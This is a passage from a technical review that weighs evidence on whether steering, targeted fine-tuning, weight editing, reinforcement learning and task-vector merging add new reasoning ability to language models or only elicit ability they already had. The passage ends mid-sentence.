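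The GSM8K percentages for the larger Qwen models mean very little because they are based on so few problems. The 82%, for example, is nine extra problems out of a possible eleven. MATH-500 scores are noisy too, as the same Qwen2.5-32B scored 59.4% in one comparison and 63.4% in the other, but the gains of 15 to 21 points are much larger than that four-point difference.

### Does the result show a latent capability?

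The argument of Venhoff and colleagues has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Steering leaves the base model's weights unchanged.
2. The steered base model solves more problems.
3. Therefore, the base model already had the capability.

The base model's weights are unchanged, but the hybrid also includes a reasoning model that can solve most of the problems alone. The reasoning model determines when to steer and chooses between candidate tokens. Suppose the base model is about to write "7 × 8 = 54", but at one of the steering strengths it proposes "56" instead. The reasoning model will probably choose "56", using its own knowledge to pick the right number from the base model's proposals.

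Some of the paper's own results suggest that this choice matters. For the three smaller base models, Venhoff and colleagues tried a short list of steering settings and then a longer one, with ten strengths and five rules for how many earlier tokens to steer. The longer list gave the reasoning model more proposals to choose from, and it raised the hybrid's score in all six comparisons, by 3 to 9 points. With the short list, steering lowered Llama's MATH-500 score to 22.4%. (The longer list also included gentler strengths, which may explain part of the improvement.)

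The vectors might also carry content, such as facts or methods that the base model lacks. Venhoff and colleagues reply that 15 vectors hold too little information to supply suitable text for hundreds of different problems. This is a good argument about the vectors themselves, but the choice of vector and strength at each steered token also carries information. With 15 vectors and six strengths, there are 90 options per token, or up to 6.5 bits. QwQ-32B steered Qwen2.5-32B at an average of 98 tokens per MATH-500 problem, so these choices could carry up to about 640 bits per problem from QwQ to Qwen. The real figure is lower because most of the choices are predictable from the text, but an answer that is a whole number below 1,000 takes only 10 bits to specify.

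The best evidence about where the gain comes from is a set of controls on this pair of models:

| Qwen2.5-32B on MATH-500 | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Unsteered | 63.4% |
| General vector only | 76.8% |
| General vector, plus family vectors chosen at random | 77.8% |
| General vector, plus random vectors in place of the family vectors | 77.2% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% |

The general vector alone produces 13.4 of the 21 points, although it represents no particular kind of step. According to o4-mini's comparison of 500 pairs of responses, the unsteered model writes a brisk numbered list, while the general vector makes it restate the problem, explain its choices and check intermediate results. This part of the gain is probably elicitation. Both versions received the same instruction to reason step by step, but an instruction to write in this fuller style might have produced much of the same gain.

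The claim that reasoning models learn *when* to use each step therefore rests on the last seven or eight points, about a third of the gap, since only these required the right vector at the right time. The control with random vectors is also some evidence against the worry about QwQ choosing tokens, since choosing among randomly disturbed proposals added almost nothing. But the random vectors had length 1, so if the trained vectors are much longer, the random ones may hardly have changed the proposals. A more convincing test would be to let QwQ choose among the unsteered model's own most likely tokens and see how far the score rises.

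Whether steering solves more problems depends on the model and the difficulty of the problems. On GSM8K, steering raised Llama's accuracy from 37.8% to 63.4%, closing a little over half of the gap to the reasoning model. On the harder MATH-500, it closed only 1.8 points of a 52-point gap. If Llama could already perform every reasoning step and lacked only the ability to time them, the larger gap should have closed too. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that smaller models have less clean steering directions. It is also possible that DeepSeek-R1's solutions taught Llama mathematics that it could not do before.

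The smallest pair did even worse, with its hybrid scoring three points below the base model on GSM8K. Nasvytis (2025) repeated that test in *Reproducibility Report for 'Base Models Know How to Reason'* and found a deficit of 15 to 19 points, depending on how a program extracted the answers. The original code uses a language model to judge answers by default, which may explain some of the difference. The replication has little bearing on the larger models.

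A model can contain a direction without having the skill that goes with it. In *Reasoning Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations*, Ward, Lin and colleagues computed a vector for backtracking from a base model's activations. Adding it made the related reasoning model backtrack, but not the base model. Further training apparently built or strengthened whatever responds to the direction. The trained vectors in the hybrid do make a base model write the sentences of a reasoning model, but writing "Wait, is that correct?" is much easier than finding the mistake.

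### Repeated sampling as independent evidence

Repeated sampling tests the same idea without a second model. If a base model already has a capability, it should sometimes solve the problem when given many attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using pass@k, which allows k attempts at each problem. The mathematics experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and several Qwen2.5 models on six benchmarks.

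The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32B base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts. In a separate run on Qwen2.5-7B, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve, but somewhat narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

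A model can reach the right number through wrong reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the GSM8K problems that each model solved in less than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. The same crossing appeared on programming tasks, where a guess has almost no chance of passing the tests.

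By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by training on its solutions outperformed its base model at every k, so it seems to have learned to solve new problems. This is consistent with the hybrid's results, where steering Qwen2.5-32B closed 91% of the gap to a model trained by reinforcement learning but 57% of the gap to a distilled one. The hybrid's results are weak evidence, though, because they include only one model trained by reinforcement learning.

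*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B failed before reinforcement learning and solved afterwards. The base model solved 23.5% of them with one random attempt each and all 29 within 64 attempts. The paper found that longer training adds a modest gain in reasoning, on top of a much larger gain from formatting. Injecting features linked to arithmetic reasoning into the base model recovered only a small part of the gain from training, a less encouraging result for steering than the hybrid's.

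### Whether longer or different training adds more

Later work disputes both the measurements and the conclusion. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) points out that estimates for neighbouring values of k reuse the same answers, so two curves can cross by chance. Yang required clear evidence that the trained model led at a small k and trailed at a larger one. Three of four trained models that Yue and colleagues had relied on failed this test. The fourth, based on Qwen2.5-7B, passed narrowly, but failed after a correction for the number of comparisons.

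The token budget can also create or hide a crossing. For DeepScaleR, a trained 1.5B model, there was no crossing at about 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a clear one at 32,000. Its base model writes longer responses and runs out of tokens more often, so a small budget understates what the base model can do.

Chen Yang then tested four models with the largest budget on 1,060 problems absent from DeepScaleR's training data. Two 1.5B models beat their base model by 8 and 11 points with one attempt but trailed it by 2 points with 128. Two 7B models showed no clear loss. The effect Yue and colleagues found is therefore real in some models, but small and far from universal. One of the two 1.5B models was ProRL, from a 2025 project arguing that reinforcement learning widens the range of solvable problems if it runs for long enough, but on this measure ProRL's range had shrunk slightly.

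Results on individual problems can differ sharply from the average, however. ProRL's base model solved two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. Hard problems improved on average, and the loss at large k came from the 2% to 3% of problems on which the trained model had settled on one wrong answer.

This leaves room for a stronger reply to Yue and colleagues. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Standard reinforcement learning made some of them solvable, but it made a larger number of previously solvable problems unsolvable, so the average showed no gain. Some of the apparent gains may be luck. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times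 in a row, so it might have solved the problem in a second set of attempts without any training.

Changing the training method has produced larger gains. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing from problems it always fails. To address this, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found 20 problems near the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, trained the model on a teacher's solutions to them, and then applied reinforcement learning. This cycle was repeated three times. Across five models with 7 to 8 billion weights, average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500 rose 9.8 points above the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

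Two of those three tests have only 30 problems each, so a single AIME problem moves a model's average by 1.1 points. Training on the teacher's solutions is also a small amount of distillation, which Yue and colleagues already thought could widen the range of problems a model can solve. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly lists distillation, curricula, search and tools among the ways to make new problems solvable. The result is good evidence that training can add capability, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning does so alone.

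*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) takes a middle position, based on how errors compound over a long solution. Suppose a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time. It will complete the solution in 0.08% of attempts and has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 95%, the model succeeds in 36% of single attempts. It can now often solve a problem it almost always failed before, without having learned any new kind of step. Whether this counts as a new capability depends on whether "capability" refers to performing each step or completing the whole solution.

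### An observation that would separate the two

For whole solutions, a new capability should appear as problems that the changed model solves regularly and the original still fails after many attempts, with suitable prompts and enough tokens. Here are invented figures for two models before and after steering:

| | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@64 before | pass@64 after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
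| Model A | 10% | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| Model B | 10% | 40% | 30% | 70% |

An ordinary accuracy test would show the same 30-point gain for both models. Model A could already solve 70% of the problems given 64 attempts, so its gain looks like elicitation. Model B now solves many problems that it previously failed in all 64 attempts, which suggests a new capability.

These averages are not enough to confirm either verdict. Model A may solve some new problems and fail as many that it used to solve, as the trained models above did, so it has to be compared with the original model problem by problem. Perhaps the original version of Model B could already solve the extra problems, but only rarely, so it has to be tested with many more attempts at the problems it seems unable to solve.

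A model may also be able to finish a solution that it never starts on its own. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) found this on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. Reinforcement learning had made the openings of some solutions very improbable, but the model could still complete those solutions when given the openings. Chen Yang got a different result on competition problems that a model could no longer solve after training. The model still failed most of them when given up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution. Giving the original model a correct opening is therefore a useful extra check, as long as the opening doesn't contain the hard part.

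The hybrid of Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B solved 105 more MATH-500 problems than Qwen2.5-32B did alone. Sampling the unsteered model many times on the newly solved problems would show how many it could already solve. If it solved nearly all of them, the capability was latent, however much QwQ helped. For any it never solved, QwQ or the vectors trained on its output may have supplied something the base model lacked.

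## Fine-tuning only the components that carry out a task

Steering a base model at the right moments requires a second model to choose them. If the base model already has components that produce good reasoning steps, it may be simpler to find those components and train only them. Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*. A circuit is a set of attention heads and neurons that together carry out a task. Earlier evidence suggested that fine-tuning often strengthens circuits a model already has, and that some circuits push towards the right answer while others interfere. Building on this, their method finds the token where a solution goes wrong, identifies the components that favour a better token, and trains only those.

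### Finding the token that decides the answer

Prakash and colleagues start with a right and a wrong solution to the same problem, both written by the model they want to improve. The model first answers by always taking the most probable token. They then sample at random to get a wrong answer if the first was right, or a right answer if it was wrong.

One of their examples is a problem about attendance at a school with 67 fourth graders, 38 of them girls. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct normally solves it, but random sampling also produced a wrong solution. The two solutions first differ after "38 are girls", where one has a comma and the other a full stop. This difference is harmless, because the model still reaches the right answer when it continues from the wrong solution's opening. The mistake comes after "6 girls were absent, but". The right solution continues with "the" and the wrong one with "no",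 presumably to say that no boys were absent.

To find this "pivotal token", Prakash and colleagues give the model the start of the wrong solution, adding one token each time, and let it finish in its usual way. The pivotal token is the first one that makes it finish with a wrong answer. If the model's usual answer is wrong, they instead search the right solution for the first token that makes it finish correctly. They call this the branching method. An alternative, the prefix method, needs less compute. It takes the first token at which the two solutions differ, which here would be the harmless punctuation mark.

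Each problem then provides one training example: the text up to "but", the desired token "the" and the undesired token "no". If sampling never produces a solution of the other kind, the problem provides no example. Like reinforcement learning, the method can only build on correct solutions that the model already writes occasionally.

### Choosing the components and training them

The next stage looks for components that favour "the" over "no". Prakash and colleagues freeze the model's weights and give a mask value m, between 0 and 1, to every MLP neuron and to three parts of every attention head. (Two of these parts, the query and the key, determine which tokens the head attends to. The third, the value, determines what it takes from them.) A component's output h becomes

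h′ = 2mh + (1 − m)h = (1 + m)h

so m = 1 doubles the output and m = 0 leaves it alone. Training adjusts only the mask values, to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = −(score of desired token − score of undesired token) + λ(m₁ + m₂ + …)

The scores are the values the model computes just before the softmax. The first part of the loss falls when doubling a component raises the score of "the" relative to "no". The second part adds λ for each component doubled, which limits how many are chosen. With λ = 0.01, doubling a neuron lowers the loss only if it widens the gap between the two scores by more than 0.01 on average.

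Prakash and colleagues double outputs only to find the components. In the last stage, they return every output to normal and train the weights of the chosen components, using the first part of the loss. They take up to 50 gradient steps, each computed from all the examples, and keep the version that does best on separate validation problems. This training is very narrow, since each solution contributes a single choice between two tokens.

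### Results on GSM-Symbolic

The test problems come from GSM-Symbolic, which turns 100 GSM8K problems into templates with changeable details such as names and numbers. Each template has 50 versions, which Prakash and colleagues divided into 26 for training, 4 for validation and 20 for testing. That makes 2,000 test problems. They trained only on templates where the model's accuracy was below 80%. The table shows results for the branching method, averaged over three runs:

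| | Unmodified | Chosen components trained | Any component trained | LoRA | Share of components chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 80.7% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 85.0% | 0.17% |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 41.1% | 52.5% | 53.2% | 57.9% | 1.59% |
| OLMo-2-13B-Instruct | 74.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% | 79.7% | 0.44% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.9% | 79.4% | 80.6% | 74.6% | 0.25% |

The largest gain from training the chosen components is 11.4 points, on Gemma-2-2B. Across the experiments, the share of components changed ranges from 0.13%, for Gemma-2-9B with the prefix method, to 1.59%. The abstract presents the largest share as if it were the smallest, with the phrase "as little as 1.59%".

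Even the 1.59% figure understates the change, because it counts a neuron and a part of an attention head as one component each. The mask includes about 4,000 of Gemma-2-2B's roughly 240,000 neurons and about 180 of its 208 query parts. A query part has far more weights than a neuron, so by a rough count the components in the mask hold about 8% of the model's weights. Since the mask includes most of the query parts, it has not localised the task very much.

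For the "any component" column, Prakash and colleagues used the same examples but no mask, so training could change any component. Accuracy was about the same as with the mask, and slightly higher on two of the four models. With the prefix method on Gemma-2-2B, the gain was 9.1 points without the mask and only 2.9 with it.

Choosing the right token made a bigger difference. With the mask, switching from the prefix method to the branching method raised the gain from 4.1 to 7.4 points on Gemma-2-9B and from 2.9 to 11.4 points on Gemma-2-2B. It also helped on both OLMo models. The method's success seems to come mainly from training on the decisive token.

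LoRA is the only outside baseline. It beat Prakash and colleagues' method on two models and did worse on the other two, but these results may understate what LoRA can do. On Gemma-2-9B, it reached 85.0% at one learning rate and 66.8% at the next higher rate, and five of the eight rates made the model worse. LoRA also trained on the ordinary training problems rather than on pairs of the model's own solutions. If those problems came with solutions in a different style from the model's own, that could explain why training hurt the model. Training a LoRA on the model's own correct solutions would have been a stronger comparison. Prakash and colleagues did not compare their method with full fine-tuning, better prompts, or training a randomly chosen set of components.

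They checked for side effects on two groups of MMLU subjects (science and humanities), TruthfulQA, and TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. With the branching method, scores changed by between −0.6 and +2.0 points, both with and without the mask. The mask prevented a clear loss in only one case. With the prefix method, Gemma-2-9B's TriviaQA score fell by 4.0 points without the mask and by 0.4 with it.

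The gains also don't show whether the model got better at new kinds of mathematics problem, because the training and test problems share the same 100 templates. The model may train on the attendance problem with 67 pupils and then be tested on it with a different number, so it could improve by learning what to write after "6 girls were absent, but" in this one story. The only other results that involve mathematics are the MMLU science scores, which include several mathematics subjects and rose by at most 0.8 points under any version of the method.

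The improvement most likely comes from eliciting an ability the model already had. Every training example comes from a problem the model can get right, and Prakash and colleagues found that most of the errors were slips in logic, such as overlooking information in the question, rather than arithmetic mistakes.

### Tuning the heads that read numbers

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) picked components differently in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*. They looked for the attention heads that LLaMA2-7B uses in simple sums. They ran the model on sentences such as "42 plus 34 is equal to" and on versions without the calculation, such as "42 nothing 34 is equal to". Then they replaced one head's output in the first sentence with its output from the second, and measured how much the score of the right answer fell.

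Fewer than 5% of the attention heads made a noticeable difference, and most of those were in the middle layers. Some attended mainly to the numbers and others to words like "plus". The MLP blocks in later layers then appeared to compute the answer. Disabling the important heads cut accuracy by around 70%, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads changed it by no more than about 2%.

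Zhang and colleagues next trained the 32 most important of the model's 1,024 heads on four sets of mathematics problems, and compared this with training every weight:

| | GSM8K | SVAMP | AddSub | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA2-7B, untrained | 14.6% | 34.7% | 30.5% | 46.0% |
| All weights | 24.6% | 50.3% | 53.7% | 40.5% |
| 32 heads | 27.4% | 55.8% | 50.6% | 46.4% |
| LLaMA2-13B, untrained | 28.7% | 45.7% | 33.7% | 54.8% |
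| All weights | 44.6% | 62.8% | 62.2% | 50.2% |
| 32 heads | 46.3% | 66.6% | 61.1% | 55.0% |

SVAMP and AddSub are sets of short arithmetic word problems. Training 32 heads improved scores at least as much as full tuning on most of the mathematics tests, and it avoided the loss of about five points on MMLU.

The side effects were smaller than with Prakash and colleagues' mask, but this does not show that the choice of heads was responsible. Training only about 1% of the weights may protect general knowledge regardless of which weights are trained. When Zhang and colleagues also trained every MLP block in the 7B model, the GSM8K score rose further, to 29.2%, while the MMLU score fell to 43.9%, so the number of weights trained clearly matters. They used random heads as a control when disabling heads, but they did not train random heads for comparison, which would be needed to test their method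 of improvement.

### Scaling up the weights used for mathematics

Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) did without training altogether. Their method, MathNeuro, from *Math Neurosurgery*, gives each weight an importance score:

importance = |weight| × size of the activations it multiplies

MathNeuro selects the top few per cent of weights on mathematics problems, excluding any that also rank in the top few per cent on reading comprehension or general knowledge. A small weight can rank highly if its input is usually large. MathNeuro then multiplies the selected weights by a constant slightly above 1.

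Across five models with 1 to 8 billion weights, this raised GSM8K accuracy by 3 to 6 points without noticeably changing scores on the other tests. The best constant was about 1.1 for the smaller models and 1.01 for Llama 3.1 8B. Christ and colleagues used only 200 GSM8K problems, so the models solved just 6 to 12 more of them. They also reported the best result from several constants and eight values for the share of weights to rank as important, so luck probably accounts for part of the gain.

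Their random control scaled the same number of randomly chosen weights. It helped some models too, though less consistently than MathNeuro.

Deleting the chosen weights had a much bigger effect. In Llama 3.2 1B, setting fewer than 2% of all weights to zero removed nearly all the model's ability on GSM8K, while scores on the other tests fell about as much as they did after deleting random weights. MathNeuro can evidently find weights that mathematics depends on, but making a weight larger doesn't necessarily improve a skill that depends on it.

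### Editing the heads behind overly short reasoning

Sun, Yan and Weng (2025) noticed in *ThinkEdit* that reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 sometimes think too briefly and get easy problems wrong, the opposite fault to Qwen3.5-0.8B's endless loops. To address this, they used the mean-difference method to get a direction for reasoning length, contrasting stretches of thinking longer than 1,000 tokens with stretches shorter than 100.

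Steering along this direction changed the length of the models' reasoning. On GSM8K, steering towards longer reasoning raised the 8B model's accuracy by about 10 points but lowered the 1.5B model's by about the same amount.

For the weight edit, they picked the 2% of attention heads whose outputs pointed most strongly towards short reasoning. They removed that part of each head's output, using the same kind of formula as Fu and colleagues' edit against distracting information. The edit changes about 0.1% of the model's weights. These are averages over ten runs:

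| | GSM8K | MMLU elementary mathematics | MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 90.8% → 93.5% | 95.1% → 96.5% | 91.5% → 91.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 82.3% → 89.0% | 96.0% → 96.1% | 87.3% → 87.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 79.2% → 83.3% | 68.5% → 86.2% | 82.2% → 82.7% |

Sun and colleagues report an average gain of 2.4 points over three models and five tests, which include the easiest and hardest levels of MATH. Nearly half of that gain comes from the 1.5B model, which improved by almost 18 points on elementary mathematics. They read the responses and found that the unedited model sometimes wrote out an answer instead of choosing one of the options, so part of the improvement is a measurement artefact. Without that result, the average gain is 1.3 points.

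The GSM8K gains are more convincing, because they appear in all three models and are several times larger than the variation between runs. They look like obstacle removal, since the models can solve these problems but sometimes stop thinking too soon. Oddly, though, the edit did not lengthen their thinking much. In the 8B model, the shortest 5% of GSM8K responses went from 73 tokens to 93, and average length over all responses rose by 3.6%. In the 1.5B model, average length fell.

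Sun and colleagues did not apply the edit to random heads. They also left the phrase "Please reason step by step" out of every prompt to test what the models do by default. Adding it might have fixed some of the short responses without the edit.

### The case against using localisation to guide edits

All four methods assume that the best place to improve a skill is where the model carries it out. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the same assumption for facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* and found that it did not hold.

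"Does Localization Inform Editing?" studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, could complete correctly, such as the fact that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain. For each fact, it used causal tracing, which measures how much a layer's activations contribute to the right answer, to find the layers that carried the fact. It then used ROME, a formula for rewriting a fact in one layer, to change the model's answer, for example from "Spain" to "Sweden". It repeated the edit at different layers and measured how far each edit moved the model towards the new answer.

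Edits did not work best in the layers that carry the fact, so localisation was a poor guide to where to edit. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edit, success was slightly lower for facts that the layer carried more strongly, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

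Those two percentages need careful interpretation because ROME succeeded almost completely at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of one or five layers, and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or making the model more confident of it. Tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation. Making the model more confident of a known fact is the closest of these goals to improving a skill, and localisation did not help there either.

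Their explanation is that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a large enough push towards "Sweden" can determine the output whichever layer it comes from. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Causal tracing may correctly locate a fact without showing which layer is best to edit.

### Whether the objection applies to skills

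Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not extend beyond simple facts. One reason they might not is that a skill has to produce a different answer for each problem, while rewriting a fact takes only one new answer for one subject. A skill therefore depends on components that receive the right information, such as heads that attend to the numbers in a problem, and a large fixed change at another layer can't replace those components.

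But the models in this section already had the skill to some degree and needed only a small adjustment. The objection does seem to apply to them, at least when training can adapt whichever components are chosen. Prakash and colleagues did as well without their mask as with it. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) reached a similar result for truthfulness, using the attention heads that Li and colleagues' inference-time intervention selects. The selected heads looked much better than random ones with the original steering formula, but when the interventions were optimised for each set of heads, 16 random heads often worked just as well.

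The edits to Qwen3.5-0.8B also fit this pattern. Random choices worked when Syed trained many weights, but not with Astra's formula or a very small trained edit, because neither can do much to compensate for a bad choice.

A different problem is that the important components can change during training. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B on tasks such as arithmetic and sentiment classification, and measured throughout training how much each connection between components contributed to the task. The important connections changed a great deal, even on a task the model had already mastered, and they changed more in the attention blocks than in the MLP blocks. Chen and colleagues associate attention with skills and MLP blocks with stored knowledge, so they conclude that choosing components before training works mainly for knowledge.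 For skills, they conclude, it may freeze components that would have become important during training.

On this view, localisation should be even less useful for skills than for facts. But even if full fine-tuning would move a skill to other components, training only the original ones may improve it just as much. Zhang and colleagues trained only attention heads and mostly matched full fine-tuning. Also, 50 gradient steps on a few hundred examples probably change a model's circuits much less than the ten passes through the data in *Navigating by Old Maps*.

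In a follow-up, *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) try to predict which components will matter after training. They first train the model briefly on 1% of the training data at 1% of the normal learning rate. From the small change in the weights, they estimate how each component's importance is changing and extrapolate to the end of training. They report that choosing components this way guides fine-tuning better than existing localisation methods. If that holds up, the choice of components does matter for learning a skill, but studying the model before training is a poor way to choose them.

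### What a random control would have to show

To show that the choice of components matters, researchers would train several random sets of components on the same examples and for the same number of steps as the chosen set. They should tune the learning rate separately for each set, since the best rate may differ. *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) describes a simple way to choose random sets of individual weights, in which each weight is trainable with a fixed probability and otherwise frozen.

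For circuits, the random sets also have to match the chosen one in the kinds of component they contain. The mask for Gemma-2-2B had 180 query parts. A random 1.59% of all components would have about three, because nearly all components are neurons, and would hold far fewer weights than the mask. Picking 180 query parts at random would solve this, but the model has only 208, so the random set would share at least 152 with the chosen one. OLMo-2-7B would make a better test, since its mask had about 376 of 1,024 query parts.

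The chosen components and random sets need to be compared on both accuracy and side effects. If the chosen set gained 5.5 points on OLMo-2-7B and ten random sets gained between 1 and 3, the choice of components would clearly matter. If the random sets also gained about 5.5 points but lost more on MMLU, localisation would be useful for protecting other abilities. If they matched the chosen set on both measures, the gain would come from the training examples.

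Training without a mask already does as well as training with one, so comparing chosen and random sets would be most informative if the sets were much smaller. Researchers could shrink both until one stops working, as Syed's random weights did on Qwen3.5-0.8B.

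## Adding task vectors from other fine-tuned models

The methods described so far all need a search or a training run on the model they improve. Much of that work may already be done, since researchers and companies have published thousands of fine-tuned models. One way to reuse that work is to compute a task vector, the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and its starting weights, and add it to another model's weights.

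People claim that the resulting "merged" models combine skills that their sources had separately. They also make the much stronger claim that a merged model does a task better than any of its sources.

### Addition, negation and analogy

Ilharco and colleagues describe three operations on task vectors (written τ). In each case, they multiply the resulting vector by a factor λ and add it to a model's weights.

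- Addition, τ₁ + τ₂, should give a model that can do both tasks.
- Negation, −τ, should make the model worse at the task.
- Analogy, τ₃ + (τ₂ − τ₁), should help with a fourth task that relates to the third as the second relates to the first.

"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" tested addition on CLIP, a family of models that match images with text, using eight tasks such as recognising traffic signs. Models with two task vectors added kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of the two separately tuned models. With all eight vectors, the best model kept 91.2%.

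The direction of a task vector matters, because subtracting task vectors cut the largest CLIP model's average accuracy on the eight tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, while a random vector of the same size cut it only to 60.9%. Both lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a general test of recognising photographs, from 75.5% to 72.9%, so this side effect is about what any change of this size to the weights would cause.

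"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" uses an analogy between task vectors to make T5, an older Google language model, classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative without any labelled Amazon reviews. The method starts with a task vector for classifying Yelp reviews, adds one for predicting the text of Amazon reviews, and subtracts one for predicting the text of Yelp reviews. T5-base reached 92.7% accuracy, compared with 90.8% for a model tuned only on labelled Yelp reviews and 93.2% for one tuned on labelled Amazon reviews.

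A model is harder to improve on a task it has already been trained on. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned T5-base on four text classification tasks, then tried adding task vectors from 427 public models and kept whichever did best on validation data. The average score rose from 78.1% to 78.6%.

### When task vectors conflict

Suppose a model has only four weights, and two task vectors change them as follows (in thousandths):

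| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task vector A | 4 | 6 | −3 | 1 |
| Task vector B | 2 | −4 | 1 | 5 |
| Plain addition | 6 | 2 | −2 | 6 |
| TIES | 3 | 6 | −3 | 5 |

The vectors have the same sign on weights 1 and 4 and opposite signs on weights 2 and 3. On weight 2, plain addition keeps only a third of A's change and moves the weight in the opposite direction from B's change. On weight 3, B's change is small and probably unimportant, but it cancels a third of A's change.

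Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, proposed three steps to reduce this interference:

1. Keep only the largest entries of each vector and set the rest to zero. Keeping three of the four here removes A's change to weight 4 and B's change to weight 3.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining entries and note the sign of the total. The totals are 6, 2, −3 and 5.
3. Average only the entries that have that sign. Weight 1 gets the average of 4 and 2. Weight 2 gets A's 6, because B's −4 has the wrong sign.

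On weight 2, TIES now applies all of A's change and none of B's. Resolving each conflict in favor of one task is better than a compromise that suits neither, but performance on B may still drop. The first step has surprisingly little effect on performance. When Yadav and colleagues kept only the largest 20% of the entries in each of eleven task vectors, the tuned models performed about as well as before.

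Merging still loses a lot of accuracy on language tasks. For T5-large, the separately tuned models averaged 88.8%, compared with 73.3% for plain addition and 76.9% for TIES. For T5-base, the figures were 82.8%, 73.2% and 73.9%, and TIES did worse than plain addition when there was no validation data for choosing the settings. A single T5-large trained on all the tasks together scored 88.1%, so the loss comes from merging and not from the model being too small to hold all the tasks.

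### Why addition can work at all

A neural network is not a linear function of its weights, so there is no obvious reason why adding two sets of changes should give both results. One condition is that the models share their starting weights, which keeps their hidden units in matching roles. A second is that the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, stays low along the straight line between them. Song and Zheng describe a measure of this:

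barrier = highest loss on the line − loss of the worse model

If two models have losses of 0.5 and 0.6, and the loss along the straight line between their weights never exceeds 0.6, the barrier is zero. The loss at the midpoint can exceed the two models' average loss by at most an amount proportional to the square of the distance between their weights, so doubling the distance quadruples this maximum excess. Fine-tuning from shared weights usually keeps the distance small.

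But a low barrier only covers points on the line between the two models. Their midpoint is θ₀ + ½τ₁ + ½τ₂, while adding both task vectors in full gives θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂, which is twice as far from the base model. The low barrier therefore doesn't explain why full addition works.

*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, 2023) identifies the missing condition as weight disentanglement, which means that each task vector changes the model's function only on inputs from its own task. If the traffic-sign vector doesn't change the model's answers about satellite photos, and the satellite vector doesn't change its answers about traffic signs, adding both vectors gives both improvements. In the paper's vision-language models, this property arose during pretraining, and fine-tuning a linear approximation of the model strengthened it.

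Nobody has fully explained where weight disentanglement comes from. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a thesis covering the same experiments, calls it an open question. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) proves that one proposed property of models would produce disentanglement and also make weight vectors perpendicular. Encouraging perpendicular weight vectors during fine-tuning improved several merging methods.

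Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, offers a complementary explanation based on gradients. If fine-tuning took just one step of size η, each task vector would be τ = −η∇L, where ∇L is the gradient of that task's loss. Then

τ₁ + τ₂ = −η∇(L₁ + L₂)

which is exactly the step that training on both tasks together would have taken. After many steps this is only approximately true, because each later gradient depends on where the earlier steps led. The approximation therefore accounts for the limits of addition as well as its success.

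These conditions fail for models trained from different random initializations, and they hold less well as two models diverge. They are also doubtful for general skills in language models. Traffic signs and satellite photos are different inputs, but reasoning and instruction following apply to the same prompts, so their task vectors are unlikely to affect separate sets of inputs.

### A task vector for reasoning

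Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, tried to isolate what reinforcement learning adds to a model. They took two public versions of Qwen2.5 that had learned from the GSM8K training problems, one through supervised fine-tuning and the other through GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. Their reasoning vector is

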